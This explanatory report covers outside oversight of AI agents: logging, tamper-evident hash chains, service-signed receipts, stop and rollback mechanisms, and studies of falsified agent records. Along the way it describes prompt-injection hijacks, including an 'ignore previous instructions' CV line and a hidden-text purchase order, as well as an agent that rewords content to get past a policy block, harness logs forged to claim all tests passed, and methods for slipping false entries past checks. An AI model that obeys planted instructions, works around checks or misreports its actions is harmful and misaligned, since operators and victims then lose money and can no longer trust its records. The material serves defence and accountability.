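# Logging, stopping and undoing the actions of AI agents from outside

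## What does it mean to deal with an agent's harm from outside the agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as sending an email, editing a database, buying goods or running code. A chatbot produces text for a person, who decides what to do about it, while an agent's output takes effect without that step. Recent agents run on large language models, as chatbots do. People use agents for programming, office work and, increasingly, shopping.

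Agents sometimes cause harm, often without anyone intending it. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which Heyneman could not afford.

Much research aims to prevent harm by making the agent behave better. People can also build systems around the agent that log its actions, raise an alarm, identify who is responsible, cut the agent off and repair the damage. These systems matter most when training has failed, so they cannot depend on the agent behaving well.

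### From a line of text to a payment

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness is the software that runs the model, calls tools on its behalf and usually writes the log. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes it as the execution system around the model, which controls what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when a run may stop.

The model acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and message for an email. The harness parses the request, passes it to the program that does the work and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) points out that software can log and replay tool calls because they have a fixed structure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)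 leaves reasoning to the model and all execution and logging to the harness. So the model never touches a bank or a mail server directly. Its requests pass through software that somebody else controls, and often on to a computer that somebody else owns.

The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. They are often the same. A service is an outside system that receives the agent's requests, such as a bank, a mail gateway or a cloud host. "Third party" covers everyone other than the agent and its operator, including services, victims, auditors and authorities. One agent product can serve thousands of people at once, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for the model and its supporting software as they run for one particular user, with their own history,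 memory and tools. The paper compares an instance to a running process on a computer. An administrator can kill one misbehaving process without shutting down the whole machine.

Outside intervention can prevent an action only before it is executed. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the pause and cancel functions in agent software, counts an action as executed at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw it by itself. For an email, this is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. A stop is any outside measure that prevents further actions, and it has to come before the commit point. After that, only a rollback can help. A rollback is either restoration, which returns a system exactly to an earlier state, or compensation, a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the old one without erasing it.

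### Why good training does not settle the matter

Agents do harm for ordinary reasons as well as unusual ones. The founder of the company behind Heyneman's agent told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that swamps another company's systems with requests. It also includes cases where operators deliberately deploy agents for fraud or intrusion.

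An agent can also take orders from the wrong person. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system may do so. Attackers have long used a similar method against databases, typing commands into web forms, but programmers can prevent this by marking the input as data, which the database will never run. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no enforced separation between instructions and data.

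David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Filters, special training and labels around untrusted text make attacks less likely to succeed but don't create the missing boundary. The practical advice mostly concerns the agent's surroundings. It is to assume that an attacker may be able to do anything the agent's tools allow, to constrain those tools with ordinary software that contains no language model, and to log enough to spot an attack, including the failed tool calls an attacker is likely to make while practising.

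### Driver training and traffic lights

Chan and colleagues turned this idea into a general proposal. They distinguish system-level interventions, which change the AI system itself through methods such as fine-tuning or prompting, from agent infrastructure, which consists of "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with the world. They compare the two to complementary ways of making roads safer. System-level interventions are like driver training, while agent infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras.

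In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan gave two reasons why training may fall short. It may not carry over to situations that developers did not foresee, and competition may push companies to release agents before they are safe enough. Harm can then also be prevented through the agent's environment. An agent trying to scam someone has to reach that person and get money moved, and if everyone refuses to deal with it, it has no effect. The published summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds a reason for outside measures that would hold even for a well-trained agent: alignment techniques don't assure the other party to a deal that a human will be held accountable if the agent does something illegal.

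The road analogy covers devices that work in different ways. A red light works only if drivers obey it. Some agent infrastructure also relies on obedience, and compliance is patchy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that some popular agent systems ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner sets rules for automated visitors. A bank that refuses a payment is closer to a locked gate, since it doesn't need the agent's cooperation. A speed camera doesn't slow the car, but makes a record tied to a number plate and leaves the authorities to act on it.

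Chan and colleagues sort infrastructure by three functions: attribution, interaction and response. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, users or other actors, for instance through agent IDs. Interaction shapes how agents deal with their counterparties. Its tools include oversight layers, which let someone intervene in an agent's actions, and agent channels, which separate agent traffic from other traffic. Response means detecting and remedying harmful actions through incident reporting and rollbacks. An incident is an event that involves an agent and caused harm or could have done so.

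The paper catalogues research directions and reports no experiments, so it shows what people could build but not how well it would work. It predicts that agent IDs will be of little use until other parties recognise them, whereas oversight layers and rollbacks will help even an operator who adopts them alone. Adoption has not followed that logic. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found the strongest convergence on attribution, while infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm was less mature and most monitoring tools were still confined to individual systems.

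Dealing with an incident involves all three functions. Someone has to record what the agent does, notice that something is wrong, trace the action to an agent and to whoever answers for it, stop the agent, and repair the damage. Tracing uses attribution, stopping uses the interaction tools, and repair uses rollbacks. The framework has no separate heading for recording, though the other steps depend heavily on it. The steps can also happen in a different order. For example, a bank can block a payment long before anyone knows who sent it.

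### Four places to put a mechanism

A mechanism inside the harness, the software around the model, has access to the most information: the text the model read, every tool call with its arguments, and every result. It can also refuse a call before anything happens. The harness is outside the model, but whether it is outside the agent is debatable. Chan and colleagues treat the software scaffolding around a model as part of the agent, yet they note that some agent frameworks already contain oversight layers. The weakness of the harness is that the same software has to both carry out a stop and report it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user cancelled a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately displayed "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and took full effect. Khan examined six widely used open-source frameworks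 and found none in which pausing, cancelling or timing out a run reliably held back its actions.

Within its own network, the operator can place a checkpoint between the harness and the world, or keep the agent's passwords and access tokens in a separate system. A checkpoint shows where requests go and, if it can read the traffic, what they contain, but not the web page that prompted them. Without help from the harness, the checkpoint can block a request and the operator can revoke the agent's credentials. Khan built such a checkpoint, a separate program that must approve each action before it takes effect, and it blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. This result holds only if no action can bypass the checkpoint. The operating system can help ensure this for network traffic, but shared files and shared memory need further measures.

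The service that receives an agent's action, such as a bank or a mail gateway, can reject or delay the request, and sometimes reverse it, whatever software the operator runs. But it sees a request from an account and may not know that an agent is involved. NatWest and Bank of America are among the lenders asking for clearer disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. The company that hosts the model is also a service. It logs each model call against a customer's account but doesn't see what the agent then does in the world, as Chocron and colleagues explain.

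The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows the difficulty when one organization detects an agent's harm and another runs the agent. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. Chocron and colleagues report that the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

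A public body, such as a regulator, a police force or an official incident registry, knows only what others report or what it can demand. But it has legal powers that no company has to find out who holds an account and to collect evidence from several firms. It may also be the only place to turn when an agent runs entirely on its operator's own hardware, where no vendor or cloud host can watch it. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from the people and agents who encounter such an agent could partly make up for this lack of monitoring. They also observed in 2025 that civil-society groups were collecting reports of AI incidents, but that nothing committed governments or industry to respond.

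### A hijacked purchasing agent

Suppose a small engineering firm runs an agent to keep its workshop stocked. The firm is both operator and principal. The agent can order from websites, pay from a business account and send email from the purchasing address. One night it searches for 40 cartons of protective gloves. A seller's page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to order 400 cartons, pay today by bank transfer and tell the current supplier that the contract is over. Within five minutes the agent has placed the order, paid €18,000 and sent the email.

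*Record.* The harness log holds the three tool calls and, if the firm configured it to keep what the model read, the hidden paragraph. The logged copy matters because the seller can delete the original the next morning. The bank, the seller and the mail gateway each hold one part of the record. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to keep the instructions and spending limits they gave an agent, and the firm needs the same records to show that it asked for 40 cartons.

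*Notice.* Nothing looks odd on the firm's network, because the agent visits shopping sites every night. The bank might query a large first payment to an unknown account. If it doesn't, the old supplier may be the first person to notice, when they read the email at nine and call about it.

*Trace.* The supplier can see which firm sent the email, but not that an agent wrote it. The firm can easily find the agent, but deciding who should bear the loss is harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines a similar purchase order and traces it to several causes: the vendor's page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to buy, and the review cycle that let the order repeat. The harm also falls on people who never agreed to the delegation, in this case the old supplier. A liability rule can divide the loss only if a record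 links these steps.

To stop the agent, the firm revokes its access to the bank account and the mailbox. That prevents a second bad order the next night, but it comes hours too late to prevent this one.

| Action | Commit point | Where a stop could have caught it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for 400 cartons | The seller's website accepts the order | Harness, firm's network | Cancellation, if the seller agrees |
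| Payment of €18,000 | The bank executes the transfer | Harness, firm's network, bank | A request to return the money, or a legal claim |
| Email ending the contract | The mail gateway hands the message over for delivery | Harness, firm's network, mail gateway | A correction, which the supplier may or may not accept |

*Repair.* The firm gave the agent permission to do all three things, but *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) stresses that permission to call a tool does not establish that anyone can undo a mistake made with it. The firm can restore its own stock database, where the agent booked in 400 cartons, if something saved the earlier state. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for several agents working on the same data. It builds this kind of saving into each tool, but classes external email and payments as unrecoverable. For those, the firm has to rely on compensation, which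 depends on other people.

Some financial firms have begun to offer refunds for agents' errors. This risks moral hazard, since a user who expects a refund has less reason to watch the agent. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by agent error when they buy through specified agents, CBS News reports. Such protection would not cover the firm in the example, because its agent followed hidden instructions to pay by bank transfer. Banks have warned that agents may steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection, according to ConsumerAffairs.

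## What should be recorded about an agent's actions, and by whom?

The firm in the glove example can repair the damage only if it can find out exactly what its agent did. A useful log entry therefore describes an action in enough detail for someone to find the same action in another party's log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a teaching example in which a firm's document agent emails an attachment to an outside recipient. Together, the firm's logs hold eight useful facts about that email.

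| Field | Entry for the email | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Finding the software that acted, and other runs of it |
| Principal | The user Alvarez | Finding the person on whose behalf it acted |
| Tool | send_email | Knowing the kind of action |
| Arguments that determine the effect | The recipient's address and the attachment's fingerprint | Knowing what the agent sent, and to whom |
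| Permission relied on | Grant g-5531 | Checking that someone authorised the action |
| Time | 10:02:14 | Putting actions in order |
| Result | Delivered at 10:02:15 | Telling a completed action from an attempt |
| Shared identifier | tx-19 | Matching entries across logs |

The result comes from the mail gateway's log, and the rest comes from the agent's log. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file or text. Any change to the content changes the fingerprint.

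Alvarez approved the grant for one particular recipient. If the entry left out the recipient, it would still show that the agent sent an email and cited a valid grant, but nobody could tell from it whether the agent had sent the attachment to that recipient or to, say, a journalist.

Without a shared identifier, entries in different logs can be hard to match. The authorization server, which issues permissions, recorded Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. Those times are enough to match the entries if this was the only email that morning, but not if the agent sent the same file to the same address twice within a few seconds, once by mistake. In Zhao's example, one email's entry has neither a shared identifier nor a grant number, and the server's log for that hour has disappeared. Zhao therefore concludes that nobody can decide whether the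 email broke the firm's rules.

### What the standards ask for

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, drafted guidance for it on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. The July 2026 version from the IETF (2026) requires a tamper-evident log, in which later changes show, with at least seven items per event:

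- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system that delegated the task, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and an identifier for the transaction or request
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause

The list covers permissions well, since they are the draft's subject, but it omits the action's arguments and result. An operator could meet the minimum with an entry showing that the agent requested and received permission to send an email, without recording the recipient. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and a successor replaced it in September 2026. According to Zhao, the successor still omits the arguments.

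*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a format with two paired records. A signed record commits to the exact request that received permission, and the other holds the fingerprint of the request that the system then sent. If the recipient changed between permission and sending, the two records would not match.

Ordinary logging software can leave the same gap. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running software. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* leaves out message content, including the arguments of tool calls, unless the application switches this recording on. OpenTelemetry's reasons include data privacy and data size. An operator who keeps the default may find after an incident that the log shows that the agent sent an email but not to whom.

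Some investigations need more than the eight fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs the action the model proposed separately from the command the software then ran. It also logs the automatic checks that evaluated the action, the human who approved it, the documents the model had read, the version of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because logging it raises privacy concerns and partly because some model providers may forbid it.

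Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured field returned only the right entry. The researchers designed both the failure and the queries, so the advantage may be much smaller in a real investigation.

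### Four possible writers

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who controls the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, documents, tool calls and their results | Programs that run after the tool call has returned | Operator |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections on the machine | What happens on other machines | Operator |
| Operator's gateway | Every request that passes through it | Actions that take another route | Operator, often through a separate team |
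| Receiving service | The request it received and what it did in response | Everything the agent did elsewhere | Service |

Most agent logs come from the harness. Figuera objects in *Notarized Agents* (2026) that this makes the agent the source of truth about its own behaviour. A bug or prompt injection that makes the agent misbehave may also corrupt the log, and the operator can rewrite the log before the principal sees it.

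Even an accurate harness log can miss later effects of an agent's actions. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) staged an attack in which an agent writes a malicious script and sets the computer's scheduler to run it every hour. The harness log can include the tool call that wrote the script. An hour later, perhaps after the agent has exited, the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. The harness logs neither event, because the scheduler runs the script without going through the harness.

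The operating system can detect the connection, since every program needs it to open files or use the network, but linking the connection to the agent is harder. An earlier recorder, *AgentSight* (2025), also monitors both network traffic and system activity, but Bao and colleagues explain that it matches them by timing and by which program started which. Neither method can link the connection to the agent when the scheduler launches the program an hour later.

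AgentLoupe instead applies labels as the agent acts. It reads the agent's exchange with the model just before encryption and gives that exchange a number. Any program the agent starts inherits the number, as does any file it writes. When the scheduler later opens the script, it inherits the number too and passes it on to the connection to the attacker. An investigator can then trace the connection back to the exchange that caused it.

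This slowed three programming tasks by between 4.5% and 8%. AgentLoupe traced both attacks that Bao and colleagues staged, but they did not measure how often it misses a link or makes a false one. Labels could also spread to files and programs that have little to do with the agent.

A gateway is easier to keep separate from the agent. In Zhao's example, a different team runs the mail gateway, which computes each attachment's fingerprint itself instead of copying the agent's. For one period, the gateway's log shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The logs don't show why they differ, because a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends that operators name a second party to keep its own log of every class of consequential action, and that they routinely compare it with the agent's log.

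Of the four, only the receiving service has a log that the operator cannot edit. That log is also the best record of whether the action took effect. However, whoever runs the service may have interests of their own. In the glove example, the seller planted the hidden instructions, so the bank's log would be more trustworthy than the seller's.

No single log covers a whole incident, so investigators have to combine several logs. In May 2026, an individual contributor submitted a draft to the IETF that would make this easier by having systems pass audit information to one another with each request.

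### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Anyone with access to a log may later want to change it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to agent traces and found that they rarely reported protection against tampering. The basic technique for preventing undetected changes is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

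In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. If rᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the function that computes fingerprints, then

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, h₀. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses SHA-256, a standard function. A checking program recomputes every fingerprint from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match the stored fingerprint.

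Suppose the purchasing agent's log has three entries, and someone at the firm later changes the payment from €18,000 to €1,800. The four-character fingerprints below stand in for real 64-character ones.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Stored after editing entry 2 only | Stored after recomputing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁: order 400 cartons | a41c | a41c | a41c |
| r₂: pay €18,000 (later €1,800) | 7e90 | 7e90, but the text now gives c2d5 | c2d5 |
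| r₃: email the old supplier | 18bf | 18bf | 5f03 |

After the edit, the checker computes the fingerprint c2d5 for the second entry, finds 7e90 in the log and reports a mismatch. The editor can replace 7e90 with c2d5, but the third entry's fingerprint depends on the second's, so the checker then reports a mismatch at the third entry. Replacing that fingerprint with 5f03 removes the last mismatch. The log is now consistent, and nothing inside it reveals the change.

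The firm could have prevented this by giving the original h₃, 18bf, to an outside party on the night of the order. This is called anchoring. The outside party needs only the last fingerprint, because it depends on all the entries before it. An auditor who compares 18bf with 5f03 can tell that someone has changed the log, though not which entry. Anchoring cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

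Log entries written after the latest anchoring can be changed without detection. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, therefore suggests anchoring after every privileged action when the risk is high, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested anchoring by creating a second, false version of a log at ten different points. Their checker detected all ten false versions when the log was anchored, but none without an anchor, because each version was internally consistent.

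The outside party can be a timestamping authority, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. They estimate that anchoring once every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Writing and chaining each entry took about 48 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time most tool calls take.

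### Public logs that anyone can check

A hash chain is awkward for a large public log because an auditor needs every later entry to check one entry against an anchored fingerprint. Transparency logs, which are public and append-only, avoid this by using a structure called a Merkle tree.

The log operator first computes a fingerprint of each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. This last fingerprint is the root. For four entries:

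root = H( H(H(r₁), H(r₂)), H(H(r₃), H(r₄)) ).

To prove that r₃ is in the log, the operator supplies two fingerprints: H(r₄) and the combined fingerprint of the first pair. The auditor computes H(r₃), combines it with these two and compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about twenty. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged.

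*NovaFabric* credits Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, with bringing this design to internet scale. A dishonest log operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent witnesses also sign the root.

### Sello: a receipt from the other side

Figuera's protocol, Sello, combines a transparency log with receipts signed by the receiving service, the most independent of the four writers. Each receipt states that a particular action took place, and only the principal can read it.

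The principal starts by creating two matching keys, a public one that encrypts and a private one that decrypts. The public key goes into the agent's authorization token, the credential that the agent presents to services. Since the token's issuer signs the whole token, the agent cannot substitute a different key. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The agent calls a service, which checks the issuer's signature and reads the principal's public key from the token.
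2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, fingerprints of the input and the output, the outcome and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the principal's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with a key of its own, which neither the agent nor the operator holds.
6. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
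7. Later, the principal searches the log for a fingerprint of the token, checks the proof and the service's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

The receipt holds only a fingerprint of the input, so the principal still needs a detailed log. If the mail gateway in the glove example had issued a receipt, the firm could compute the fingerprint of the request in its harness log and compare it with the one in the receipt. A mismatch would show that the log was wrong, but the firm could not recover the original text from the receipt.

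Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. On a laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and a principal took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include the time a public log needs to accept an entry. A service could answer the agent first and submit the receipt afterwards.

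Missing and false receipts are larger problems for Sello than speed. An agent that deletes local files, or deals only with services outside the scheme, produces no receipts, so the principal sees an empty log and cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acted without leaving a record there. A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. Receipts from several services make this harder, since a real purchase should leave traces at both the seller and the bank. A log operator could also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. Submitting each receipt to several logs would reduce that risk.

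The main obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests that it could change with a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only when a receipt exists, or customers willing to pay more for services that issue them.

Figuera also compares Sello with seven other receipt schemes. In most of them, the agent, its platform or a proxy on the operator's side signs the receipt, so a dishonest operator could forge it. Signet is closest to Sello because the server that receives a tool call can sign the response with its own key. Figuera's comparison table marks Signet as lacking signatures from the receiver, which seems inconsistent with that description.

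*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses web proofs, which avoid the adoption problem because the service does not have to change. A notary joins the encrypted connection between the agent's computer and the service. Neither the computer nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and the notary signs a commitment to the exchange without being able to read it. The operator can later reveal selected parts of the exchange, and anyone who trusts the notary and the service can confirm that those parts are genuine.

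Web proofs take far more time than Sello's receipts. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary call took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, the first message took about 2.5 seconds and the 32nd about 6.6, because each call resends the growing conversation. The delay may be acceptable for an occasional large payment. The operator can still withhold a proof, so web proofs can confirm only the exchanges it discloses.

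### Keeping the log from becoming a leak

A log that records every recipient, document and result exposes information about the people involved, including some who never dealt with the agent. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content, or identifiers that link one record to another. It calls for operators to control access to the logs, collect only the data they need, and limit how long they keep it.

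Some data are dangerous to log. An attacker who finds an access token in a log file may be able to use it to act as the agent. The IETF draft therefore advises services to log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token.

Fingerprints can replace other content too, but they protect short, guessable values poorly. Anyone who suspects that an email went to a particular address can compute that address's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log. The original content also can't be recovered from a fingerprint. The firm could use a fingerprint of the seller's web page to verify a saved copy of the hidden instructions, but if nobody had saved one, the text would be lost.

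Encryption keeps a record's content and restricts who can read it, but the metadata may still leak. Sello encrypts the body of each receipt and leaves the signing service and the fingerprint of the agent's token visible. An outsider can therefore see which services an agent used under one token, and roughly how often.

Bindschaedler and colleagues store the encrypted content separately from the hash chain, which holds only fingerprints and basic details such as the tool and the time. The software derives a separate key for each entry from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, and the auditor cannot work out the others. This protection fails if a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key, which opens every entry in the batch.

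The same arrangement lets the operator erase personal data from a log that nobody is supposed to alter. Destroying the keys makes the content unreadable but leaves the fingerprints in place, so the chain still passes its checks. Deleting one entry's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. Whether destroying keys counts as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends partly on whether the remaining details still identify a person.

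## Can someone who was not there trust the record?

An insurer or court that examines an incident months later has little to go on except the record, which can be wrong in three ways. Suppose the firm in the glove example gives its insurer the purchasing agent's log. Someone may have changed an entry since the night of the order, for instance from €18,000 to €1,800, which is a failure of integrity. The log may be incomplete because the harness never recorded the email to the old supplier. Or the harness may have written a false entry to begin with, such as one stating that the agent ordered 40 cartons when it did not.

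Most protections for agent logs address only integrity. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades these protections on four levels: none, append-only storage, a hash chain, and signatures that an outsider can verify. Even a signed log shows only who vouched for the entries and that nobody has changed them since.

A complete log must also include the actions that didn't succeed. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email and is blocked by a policy check. The agent changes the content, tries again, and sends the new email with human approval. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

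### False records with valid hash chains

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether a hash chain can detect a record that is false from the start. They modified aider, a harness for programming agents, and had it chain its own log. In 14 runs it left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming the agent had re-run every test and all had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because the harness had computed the fingerprints from the false log. Anchoring would not have helped, since the outside party would have received a fingerprint of the false log.

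Ordinary software can also leave gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, or adds an argument it doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified software 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of the model's 412 tool calls, 37 were missing from the saved records, spread across 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained several calls, 14 had a rejected argument, and two remain unexplained.

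The refused calls never ran, so their absence from the record matters little to an investigator listing the damage, but it matters more to one who wants to know what the agent attempted. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises operators to log failed tool calls.

Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from several harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a record alone whether it is one of the 33.

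They also looked for better logs in the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three write their own append-only audit log, and one of these adds a checksum. The other thirteen have nothing comparable. Language models read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. Models from two companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and neither company's model found a record that met the standard. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other ratings but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

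### How well readers spot a false record

A careful reader might still notice a problem. To measure this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs in total. Three models and a panel of people then read the records. With each record, they also received the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

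The records were useful for finding what had gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none did so in more than 17%. Part of the success came from the two outside items, since with those alone Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on and state whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported them. A command's output counts as support, but the agent's later remark that all checks passed does not. Gemini labelled 96% of its quotations as supported, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage found support for only 41%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 87% and 69% for Claude.

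Dai and colleagues then altered a copy of each of 115 records by removing one entry, changing one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or adding one for an event that never happened. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy and had to decide whether someone had tampered with it. The last column applies the readers' detection rates to a hypothetical batch of 100 records, ten of them altered.

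| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Flags in a batch with 10 altered and 90 clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 5 correct, 5 false |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 5 correct, 18 false |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 9 correct, 38 false |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 4 correct, 9 false |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged about two in five of the clean originals. Additions were easier to notice than removals. DeepSeek flagged 80% of the copies with an invented entry but only 22% of those with a missing one.

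These rates apply to careful tampering. The researchers revised their alteration script over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown it beside the original. Cruder edits would probably be easier to catch.

Asking directly whether a record was faithful helped with invented text but not with omissions. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models this question about the aider records, including the 28 false ones. Claude called all 14 records with the invented paragraph unfaithful. It said the same of 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also of 5 of 13 honest ones, so it could not reliably tell an incomplete record from a complete one. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

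### Comparing two accounts of the same run

If a second writer, separate from the harness, records the same actions, a reader can compare the two records. Dai and colleagues placed such a writer at the two points that a harness cannot avoid. One program sat between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply. Another logged the processes that the harness started, how they ended, and the files that changed. The harness could not edit either log.

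Software then compared the outside log with the harness's record. A message found only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's record, while one found only in the harness's record was invented or rewritten. The software matches text literally, without a language model, but each record format needs its own short set of rules, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

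The comparison caught all 28 false aider records. The most realistic test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. Dai and colleagues finalized every rule and exemption before the first run, and the software examined each record without access to an unaltered copy.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
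| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses, some exemptions added later | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs makes the software look more accurate than it was. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of those flags had one harmless cause. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic doesn't contain it. The GPT-5.5 results are more convincing, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit them. The software also flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared them with the outside log of a different task, which shows that the rules were not too lax to flag anything.

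Dai and colleagues next gave a model the rules and the outside log, and asked it to add false entries that would escape notice. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the software checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A stricter rule, which lets each logged sentence account for only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

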